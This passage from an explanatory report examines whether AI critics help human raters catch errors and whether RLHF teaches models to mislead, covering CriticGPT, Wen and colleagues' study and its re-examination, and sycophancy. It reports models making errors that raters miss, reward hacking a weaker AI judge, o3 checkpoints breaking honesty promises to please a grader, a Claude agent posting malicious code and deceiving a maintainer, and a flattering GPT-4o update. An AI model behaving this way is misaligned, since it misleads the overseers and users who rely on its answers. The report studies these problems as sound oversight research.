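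Raters with help found about 50% more faults than raters without it. When assessing summaries written by the model, they criticised 78%, compared with 54% for raters without help, and gave an average score of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Raters might have given lower scores because they accepted false criticisms. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and record what the flaw was. Raters with help found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without help. The writers of these summaries judged a similar share of each group's criticisms valid (71% with help, 73% without), so raters with help were not simply accepting more bad ones.

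The task was fairly easy, however. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. The researchers had first tried to measure the effect on comparisons, but found that task harder to work with. Models were also better at recognising flawed summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them, and larger models did not clearly narrow this gap.

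### How contractors planted bugs

The CriticGPT project made deliberate flaws the main source of its training data. McAleese and colleagues call the procedure tampering, and illustrate it with a short Python function:

1. A contractor takes a programming request and ChatGPT's answer. In the example, the user wants a function that makes a list of n empty lists, and the answer correctly uses `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates a new empty list n times.
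2. The contractor edits the answer to introduce a subtle bug. Here, the line becomes `[[]] * n`, which creates one empty list and refers to it n times.
3. The contractor explains the bug as if they had found it in a code review: all n entries are the same list, so changing one changes them all.
4. The contractor checks the altered program with an AI critic, and makes the bug harder if the critic finds it too reliably. The critic was supposed to miss each bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.
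5. The contractor then ranks four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own explanation.

A reviewer who runs the function once and looks at the output will not see the bug in the example. For n = 3, both versions display three empty lists. If the user then adds 5 to the first list, the correct version changes only that list, but the altered version shows a 5 in all three.

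Checking each bug against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the researchers and the models. The comparison between people and models was also probably not biased towards the models, because contractors were selecting for bugs that a model sometimes missed. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on similar bugs, but ChatGPT beat the reviewers without it.

### Why a known bug helps people rank critiques

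Ranking critiques of an ordinary program is nearly as hard as reviewing the program. Suppose one critique warns about an obscure feature of a library and another complains about a function's name. The rater has to find out whether the warning is true and whether both critiques missed something worse. A rater who can't may choose the better-written critique. Many ordinary programs also have no serious fault, so ranking critiques of them does little to train the critic.

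When a bug has been planted, the rater can start with the much simpler question of whether the critique mentions it. In the example, the rater can easily tell that a comment about n references to the same list finds the bug, and that a comment saying `n_lists` is not a descriptive name misses it.

Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. Agreement alone would not show that they were right, but they also had a description of the bug from the person who inserted it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests graded by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement among contractors led to a worse reward model.

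The record covers only the planted bug, but a program can have others. The researchers' own illustration includes a second function, `reverse_list`, which uses the code `input_list[:-1:]`. This returns the list in its original order without the last item, instead of reversing it. The paper does not comment on this error, and a critique that pointed it out would be correct but would earn no credit for finding the planted bug.

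### Training the critic

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with the usual RLHF steps. It trained the reward model on contractors' overall rankings of critiques, along with some data from ordinary ChatGPT training. CriticGPT started from the same pretrained model as ChatGPT and took less computing to fine-tune. The researchers roughly estimated that getting the same improvement in catching planted bugs from a larger model alone would take about 30 times as much pretraining computing.

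They then added a search step, because the critic trained by reinforcement learning tended to be cautious and leave things out. Each critique quotes parts of the program and comments on them. The search forces the critic to start another quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It repeats this for four rounds, producing 28 candidates. The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

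score = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two quoted passages gets 1.2 from the reward model, and one with four gets 0.9. With λ at 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.4 to 1.3. With λ at 0.2, the longer one wins by 1.7 to 1.6. OpenAI can therefore adjust the critic's thoroughness without retraining it. At the setting used for most of the results, critiques quoted an average of four passages.

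### Finding more bugs and inventing more

Longer critiques catch more real bugs, but they also contain more trivial complaints and invented problems. In one of the paper's samples, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a directory called /safedir. The function checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that someone could bypass this check with a directory named, for example, /safedir2. It then criticised the function for opening files only for reading, and overstated how serious this was. In another sample, at least one of CriticGPT's comments on an encryption program described a problem that did not exist.

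McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out would mean collecting data and training a model separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive. A simplified example shows why the balance matters. Suppose a rater compares a working program with a buggy one and relies entirely on the critic. If the critic reports a serious problem in only one program, the rater chooses the other. Otherwise, the rater guesses. Let d be the chance that the critic detects the real bug, and f the chance that it invents one in the working program. If these are independent,

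chance of choosing the working program = 1/2 + (d − f)/2

A cautious critic that detects 60% of bugs and invents one 10% of the time leads raters to the right choice 75% of the time, but this falls to 70% with a more thorough critic that detects 90% of bugs and invents one 50% of the time. Raters can do better by checking the critic's claims, provided they can tell which are false.

### People, critics and both together

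To test CriticGPT on naturally occurring errors, the researchers used programs that an earlier rater had scored poorly while describing a clear fault. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them:

| Critiques compared | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person working alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT and a person working alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |

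In the paper's abstract, 63% is how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to human ones. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. The paper's margins of error are two to three points at 69% confidence, so conventional 95% margins would be about twice as wide. On programs with planted bugs, which resembled most of the critic's training data, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

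People working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could change anything in it. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. This setup left a record of what the model had contributed, unlike the secret chatbot use for which contractors have lost their jobs. The combined critiques were much more thorough than critiques by people working alone. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than people working alone produced.

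However, the combined critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, and contractors preferred them to human critiques no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's. People helped mainly by removing false claims, which depends on recognising that the claims are false.

The sample of naturally occurring errors is also biased, because a rater had already caught every one of them. It leaves out the errors that raters miss, which are the ones they most need help with. Contractors found the naturally occurring errors easier to catch than the planted ones, and less severe.

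### The answers first rated flawless

In another experiment, the researchers looked for errors that raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT, without the search step, on a large number of ChatGPT answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. If CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

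It would be wrong to conclude that critiques made raters four times as likely to find errors. The 24% is a share of the flawless-rated answers in which the critic raised a problem, while the 6% is a share of flawless-rated answers in general. Since the paper does not report how often the critic raised a problem, the total number of errors found with its help is unknown. For 1,000 answers rated flawless, the possibilities include:

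| Answers in which the critic raises a problem | Downgraded with the critique | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 2.4% |
| 250 | 60 | 6% |
| 500 | 120 | 12% |

Ordinary second ratings would downgrade about 60 of the 1,000 answers. The critic would have to raise a problem in more than a quarter of the answers to produce more downgrades than that.

Even for the answers CriticGPT picked out, the experiment does not show how much reading the critique helped. CriticGPT may have picked weaker answers, which a second rater would have marked down more often even without a critique. Some contractors may also have accepted a false criticism. Researchers could separate these effects by having people review the same answers with and without the critiques, and by checking the disputed answers independently.

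The figures do support using the critic to choose which answers people should review again. On a second review, people substantially downgraded 24 of every 100 answers the critic had picked out, compared with about six of every 100 rated again without it.

### Do better critiques produce better models?

OpenAI wanted better critiques to train better models, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They say the ideal test would compare code written by models trained with and without this help. Because that was expensive, they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model.

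For that to work, the critique first has to improve the rater's verdict. The researchers tested this in a lesser-known experiment. They took difficult competition problems and used test suites to find one passing and one failing solution to each. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and seeing critiques of both solutions made no significant difference.

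The result may reflect the limits of that critic more than the limits of assistance in general. The researchers used an early version without the search step. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to such hard problems, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique. Contractors also had less time and fewer tools than the reviewers in the main study. Still, this was the paper's only test of whether critiques helped people choose the program that worked, and its findings were broadly negative.

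Better verdicts would then have to produce a better reward model. An assistant that fixes many scattered mistakes could still do harm if it gives every rater the same wrong advice, because shared errors do not average out. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases of this kind. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a small example, in which a Claude model reviewed a function with a bug in how it interpolated, or estimated values between known points. In all five runs, the model questioned an assumption about sorting instead and declared the implementation correct. The experiment had only five functions, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

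The programs in the CriticGPT study were also short. The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens, and none required the critic to look through several files. Most of the bugs were each confined to one part of the code, whereas a bug in a large program can arise from the way distant parts interact. The bugs people plant may also differ from the mistakes a model makes when it writes code. The researchers suggest training models to insert the bugs instead.

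### From CriticGPT to reviewers that run the code

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling process. It has not published a comparison of models trained with and without them. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because it was designed for simpler tasks. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. Their post was about reviewing code for software developers, so it does not settle whether OpenAI's raters ever used the critic.

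The newer reviewer can read a project's entire codebase and run programs. In OpenAI's tests, giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical problems while raising fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues decided that developers would ignore a reviewer that wasted their time, so they accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for more reliable comments. They wanted comments for which this value is as high as possible:

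P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves a developer 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves 41 minutes on average. One with a 20% chance loses 1 minute, so the reviewer should leave it out.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses when training models to write code, accepting more false alarms in order to catch as many errors as possible. That may suit a system that can generate many programs and discard some good ones, but it suits a rater choosing between two programs less well, because a false alarm about the better program can lead the rater to pick the worse one.

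By late 2025, developers were changing their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes, and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These rates do not measure how often the comments were right, and Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk".

### Whether help improves human verdicts

Other researchers have tested whether people judge code better with AI help. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. The developers worked alone, with a GPT-4 review, or with a review that the researchers had written to list every planted fault but presented as automatic.

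Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly looked at the parts of the program it mentioned. They found a greater number of minor faults than developers working alone, but not of serious ones. Even developers given the complete list of faults saved no time, since they still had to understand and check each comment. Most of the planted faults made programs harder to maintain rather than making them give wrong results, so the experiment only partly tests bug-finding. Still, it suggests that a critique can narrow a reviewer's search as well as extend it.

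Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller judgement in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a result has a certain property, and asked whether each assertion was correct. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy.

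One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion for it, but only 10% recognised that a plausible alternative was wrong. The alternative would have rejected some correct results when the first list contained duplicates.

AI-written explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Incomplete explanations made people less accurate than exact ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes. Its finding about people may well hold for longer, because a plausible wrong explanation is no easier to recognise when it comes from a better model.

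In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had participants use the internet to check GPT-4's answers to questions outside programming. Participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment, participants discussed difficult questions with GPT-4. Showing them arguments for both possible answers beforehand improved their accuracy on questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that raters may simply defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation.

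The best AI reviewers are now much stronger than those in most of these experiments. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to public software projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Results were substantially worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The measure does not count false comments, and Yang and colleagues did not test people working with the AI reviewers. A stronger assistant should help a rater more, but a rater who contributes mainly by deleting its false claims may have less to add.

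In debate, a possible alternative to a single critique, AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, in an experiment designed so that about half of them started with the wrong belief. For code, the evidence comes mainly from AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate on code, logic and mathematics helped weaker AI judges more than hearing from a single adviser, provided the judges were capable enough. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to use people with no programming experience as judges. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy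 questions.

None of these experiments tested whether AI help makes people more accurate at comparing programs written by 2026 models. Such a test would need programs that researchers already knew to be correct or incorrect, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) predicts that reliable expert labels will become harder to collect. In one of the paper's experiments, raters improved with practice until AI assistance no longer helped them, so a brief trial with new raters could overstate the benefit to experienced ones.

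## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead? A study and its re-examination

The reviewers in the CriticGPT study missed bugs that other contractors had planted on purpose. RLHF could produce similarly hard-to-spot errors without anyone planting them, because a policy trained for raters' approval earns reward when they approve a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model's mistakes harder to catch, and reported that it does. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A year later, other researchers found serious faults in how the models had been trained.

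### An effect nobody intended

If the reward shares people's weaknesses, training on it may raise their approval even when the answers are no more correct.

Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry". Most earlier studies of misleading models had produced the behaviour deliberately, for example by prompting a model to deceive or training it on a reward designed to be exploited. Wen's team claimed to have found it under standard training practices, so their conclusion depends heavily on how realistic the training was. "Misleading" here describes an answer's effect on the evaluator, whether or not the model intends it.

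### Reading questions and programs

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers, so they could tell when an evaluator was wrong:

| | Reading questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose one of two answers about a long passage and argue for it | Write a Python solution to an algorithmic problem |
| Dataset | QuALITY, with passages of about 5,000 tokens | APPS, with an average of 34 tests per problem |
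| Standard of correctness | The answer chosen by three to five people with no time limit | Passing every test |
| Pretrained model | Llama 2 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B |
| Reward | A reward model trained on human judgements | Passing the two simplest tests |
| Evaluators | 35 people hired through Upwork | 10 computer science or electronic engineering students |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

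Each model first learned to imitate good answers and then went through reinforcement learning with PPO. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons between two models' answers, made by visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.

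The researchers hired 45 people for the reading questions and 20 for the programs, then dismissed those who did badly on ten practice items. Some candidates for the programming task had submitted evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's work. The final interface prevented evaluators from copying the code but let them run it on their own inputs.

Evaluators stated how confident they were that an answer was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval. When judging programs, they earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and nobody judged the same question twice.

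In the reading task, an evaluator would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words) in three minutes. Most evaluators could only search for the parts that seemed relevant and decide whether the model's argument fitted them.

### Approval without correctness

Reinforcement learning raised approval in all three experiments, while correctness barely improved:

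| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points, from about 30 in every 100 wrong programs before reinforcement learning to 48 after it. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only from problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which problems the model could solve does not explain the rise.

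The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 before training, and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes with the trained model, but with so few people, the increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049; the conventional threshold is 0.05).

The reading evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time before reinforcement learning. Guessing between two answers would give an error rate of 50%, and after the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than that.

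In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness and had people evaluate its answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than with the flawed rewards. For programs, evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether their judgements were right. This is good evidence that the choice of reward affects whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers convincing.

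### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

Before reinforcement learning, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although neither the model nor its reward had used those tests.

One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a line. Tickets cost 25 rubles, and each customer has a single note of 25, 50 or 100. The starting model's program looked up the notes of the two previous customers, even at the front of the line, where there were none. The evaluator spotted this quickly. The trained model's program was also wrong, but less obviously. The evaluator wrote five tests, saw it pass them all, and accepted it.

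The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into small named parts, and more possible paths through the code. In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model put the faulty logic in a short function called `check`, where the evaluator could easily find it. The trained model used nested loops and conditions, so the evaluator relied on tests instead. Its program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full APPS test set for that problem, while the starting model's program, which the evaluator rejected, passed 58.3%.

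Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. A detector that catches deliberately trained sabotage may therefore miss ordinary errors that training has made less visible.

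### Two simple tests instead of a rater

Wen and colleagues lacked enough human evaluations of code to train a reward model, so they used tests instead of raters to score programs during reinforcement learning. They based the reward on a pilot study in which participants checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, mostly with simple inputs. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most attempts by the starting model had passed.

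To justify this substitute, they measured how closely different verdicts matched, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Verdicts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two human evaluators | 0.63 |
| The two simplest tests and a human evaluator | 0.59 |
| Real correctness and a human evaluator | 0.49 |

The two tests predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did, and better than the program's actual correctness did. They are therefore a reasonable guide to which programs people would accept, but a reward model trained on people's verdicts could still have had a different effect on the policy.

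Nvidia instructed its raters to consider comments and coding style, and a reward model trained on such judgements would probably favour clear code. A reward based on two tests does not measure clarity. Real raters might have penalised the tangled programs that later fooled the students, so this change in style is weak evidence about what human approval teaches.

The code experiment shows more directly what happens when developers train a model on a few easy tests and people then check its work with similar tests. This still matters in practice because developers now train coding models largely on automatic checks. Larger test suites leave fewer gaps but fail in other ways.

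### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the study, and describe their re-examination in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR's blog track. They first reproduced the training result for reading questions with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen's team had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

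They traced this to the training code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of cases it was not. GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was a fairly reliable judge of this.

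The reward models had even less information, receiving the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, but the policy could still earn more reward by writing a more plausible argument for whichever answer it chose.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the full story for both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

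Because several things had changed at once, they ran another version that kept the new model but brought back the shortened stories and a reward model that was not given the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Comparing the two runs shows that access to the story made a large difference. But accuracy did not fall in the second run as it had in the original experiment, so the missing text does not explain all of the original result.

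Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, had disappeared even in that second run. They define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition they are right. But Wen's hypothesis requires only that approval rise without a matching gain in correctness. The reward increased in that run while accuracy hardly changed, which is consistent with the model's arguments becoming more persuasive. Testing whether they did would require human evaluators, and the re-examination did not use any.

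### The reply, and what nobody reran

Wen's team replied that it had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document. Human judges in earlier research on debate had also worked without the full text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that Wen's paper didn't mention the missing story or the shortened stories.

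The reply is somewhat convincing about the reward model. Google's raters had to judge medical answers they did not understand, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn little about accuracy. The reply is less convincing about the policy. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would not normally remove nine-tenths of it, even though, as Wen's team pointed out, common training software shortens long texts and many companies cannot afford to train on them. Removing that much left the model with little to learn except how to persuade.

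The code experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The software limited each problem description to 384 tokens, which truncated 30% to 35% of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have pushed the model towards dense programs that people found hard to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

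The experiment that rewarded real correctness supports their caution. It probably used the same limits, which would have pushed the model to write short programs there too, yet false positives rose much less. The limits may have made the effect larger, but the reward probably caused much of it.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the code training, or the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, though that reward model had also not been given the story. Each of their runs took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and they could do only one run at a time.

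The code result is therefore weaker but still holds. Ten students accepted more wrong programs from the model after it was trained on two easy tests. The reading result has a more serious problem. People did accept more wrong answers from those models, but the models were trained under conditions a careful developer would avoid. The figures should not serve as estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

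### The argument without the experiment

The general argument does not depend on Wen's data. It has five steps:

1. **Raters accept some wrong answers.** OpenAI's experienced code reviewers missed many planted bugs, and Wen's students accepted 29.6% of wrong programs even before reinforcement learning.
2. **The reward has the same blind spots.** A reward model trained on raters' verdicts gives a high score to the kind of wrong answer that they usually accept.
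3. **The policy sometimes makes errors that raters miss.** Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the policy already produces at least occasionally.
4. **Those errors are more common among high-scoring answers than among the policy's answers in general.**
5. **Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.**

Errors that raters miss therefore become more common. The fourth step in this argument is the easiest to overlook. If correct answers score much higher than convincing wrong ones, training may reduce both the errors raters catch and the ones they miss.

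Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. With the drift penalty β from the reward formula near the start of this report, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The change in how often any behaviour occurs is then

change in frequency = Cov(behaviour, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

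where both terms are calculated over the starting model's answers. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the behaviour tends to occur in answers with high rewards. Training makes the behaviour more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative.

An invented example shows what this means for hidden errors. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and every answer with a hidden error, and reject every answer with a visible error. Training then makes each approved answer four times as likely relative to each rejected one. The model can sometimes solve one problem but can never solve the other:

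| | Solvable problem, before | Solvable problem, after | Unsolvable problem, before | Unsolvable problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden error | 20% | 29% | 20% | 50% |
| Visible error | 40% | 14% | 80% | 50% |
| Approved by raters | 60% | 86% | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 33% | 67% | 20% | 50% |

On the solvable problem, training makes the model correct more often, even though the share of its errors that raters accept doubles. A rising false positive rate therefore does not by itself show that training has made a model worse. It does mean that approval overstates the improvement, by 9 points in this case, and that the remaining errors are harder to find.

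On the unsolvable problem, all the extra approval comes from hidden errors. Cutting the stories made most of Wen's reading questions unsolvable, and restoring the text made many of them solvable. Better models can solve more problems, but they do not remove the concern, because people then give them harder problems, on which raters are also more likely to miss a mistake.

To see how often the covariance is positive in practice, Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. When the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with mistakes increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

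Another theoretical result concerns raters who see only part of what a system has done. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers behind it, explains it to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. He can sweep dirt under the furniture, which makes the house look cleaner than it is. Or he can keep carrying a broom past his parents while they watch television, which shows them that he is working but wastes time and annoys them.

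Emmons and his colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that a policy that is the best possible at looking good to the rater, but not at the real task, must show at least one of the two. The definitions compare the policy with one that does the real task as well as possible, and do not depend on what the system knows or intends. A policy can learn either behaviour by trial and error.

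Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general argument, and say that models have already learned to mislead people in products trained on ordinary users' feedback. They doubt only that Wen's experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

### The same pattern with an AI judge

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Wen's human study with the faults corrected. The closest later experiment is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct, and the reward was based on its verdicts. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

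The trained model and its judge both had the question, so this setup avoids the main fault in Wen's reading experiment. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, and the trained model started slightly below that level. Its accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then declined as further training exploited the judge's mistakes, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became a steadily poorer guide to which answers were correct.

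Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training the same model to criticise its solutions before the judge decided. With this debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, compared with 77.3% from training directly on the answer key. Critiques had to be limited to 150 words, because otherwise the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong.

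This is better evidence for the general argument than Wen's reading experiment, but an AI judge made the mistakes. People may make different ones, and a company can replace its raters or change their instructions during training, whereas this judge stayed the same throughout.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language instead of wrong verdicts. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. On marketplace tasks, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and true but misleading statements. On political questions, the same four faults increased by 4% to 10%. The study does not show whether evaluators missed this language or noticed it and liked the answers anyway.

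### Models that act on what they expect a grader to reward

Wen's hypothesis doesn't require the policy to have any concept of a rater, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the rater accepts. A model that can reason about its own training could also work out what the rater wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

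A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's behaviour came to depend much more on which grader the documents described.

This training run used automatic graders and focused on capabilities, with no safety training, so it does not show how the released o3 behaves or what human raters would have taught it. But it suggests a problem for any developer who checks a model by rating its answers. A model that follows the grader will look the same as one that follows the developer's wishes until the grader rewards something the developer does not want.

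Paul Christiano helped to develop RLHF and was a lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix, because it rewards models for scoring highly and does not teach them to want to help people. They also said that models are learning to game the grading.

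Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub during a safety evaluation. It then created a false identity to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. The agent deceived a person to complete a task, but it is unclear from this episode whether training on human approval contributed.

A few days later, Christiano discussed remedies in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). According to Patel's summary, fixing flawed rewards and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligent AI under control.

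## Ratings that reward agreement, confidence and length

A model can also win approval by telling people what they want to hear, without hiding anything. Researchers call this sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The update had added a reward based on ratings from ChatGPT users, who favor answers that please them. Paid raters follow instructions, but their choices show related weaknesses.

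### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, reports that the model praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

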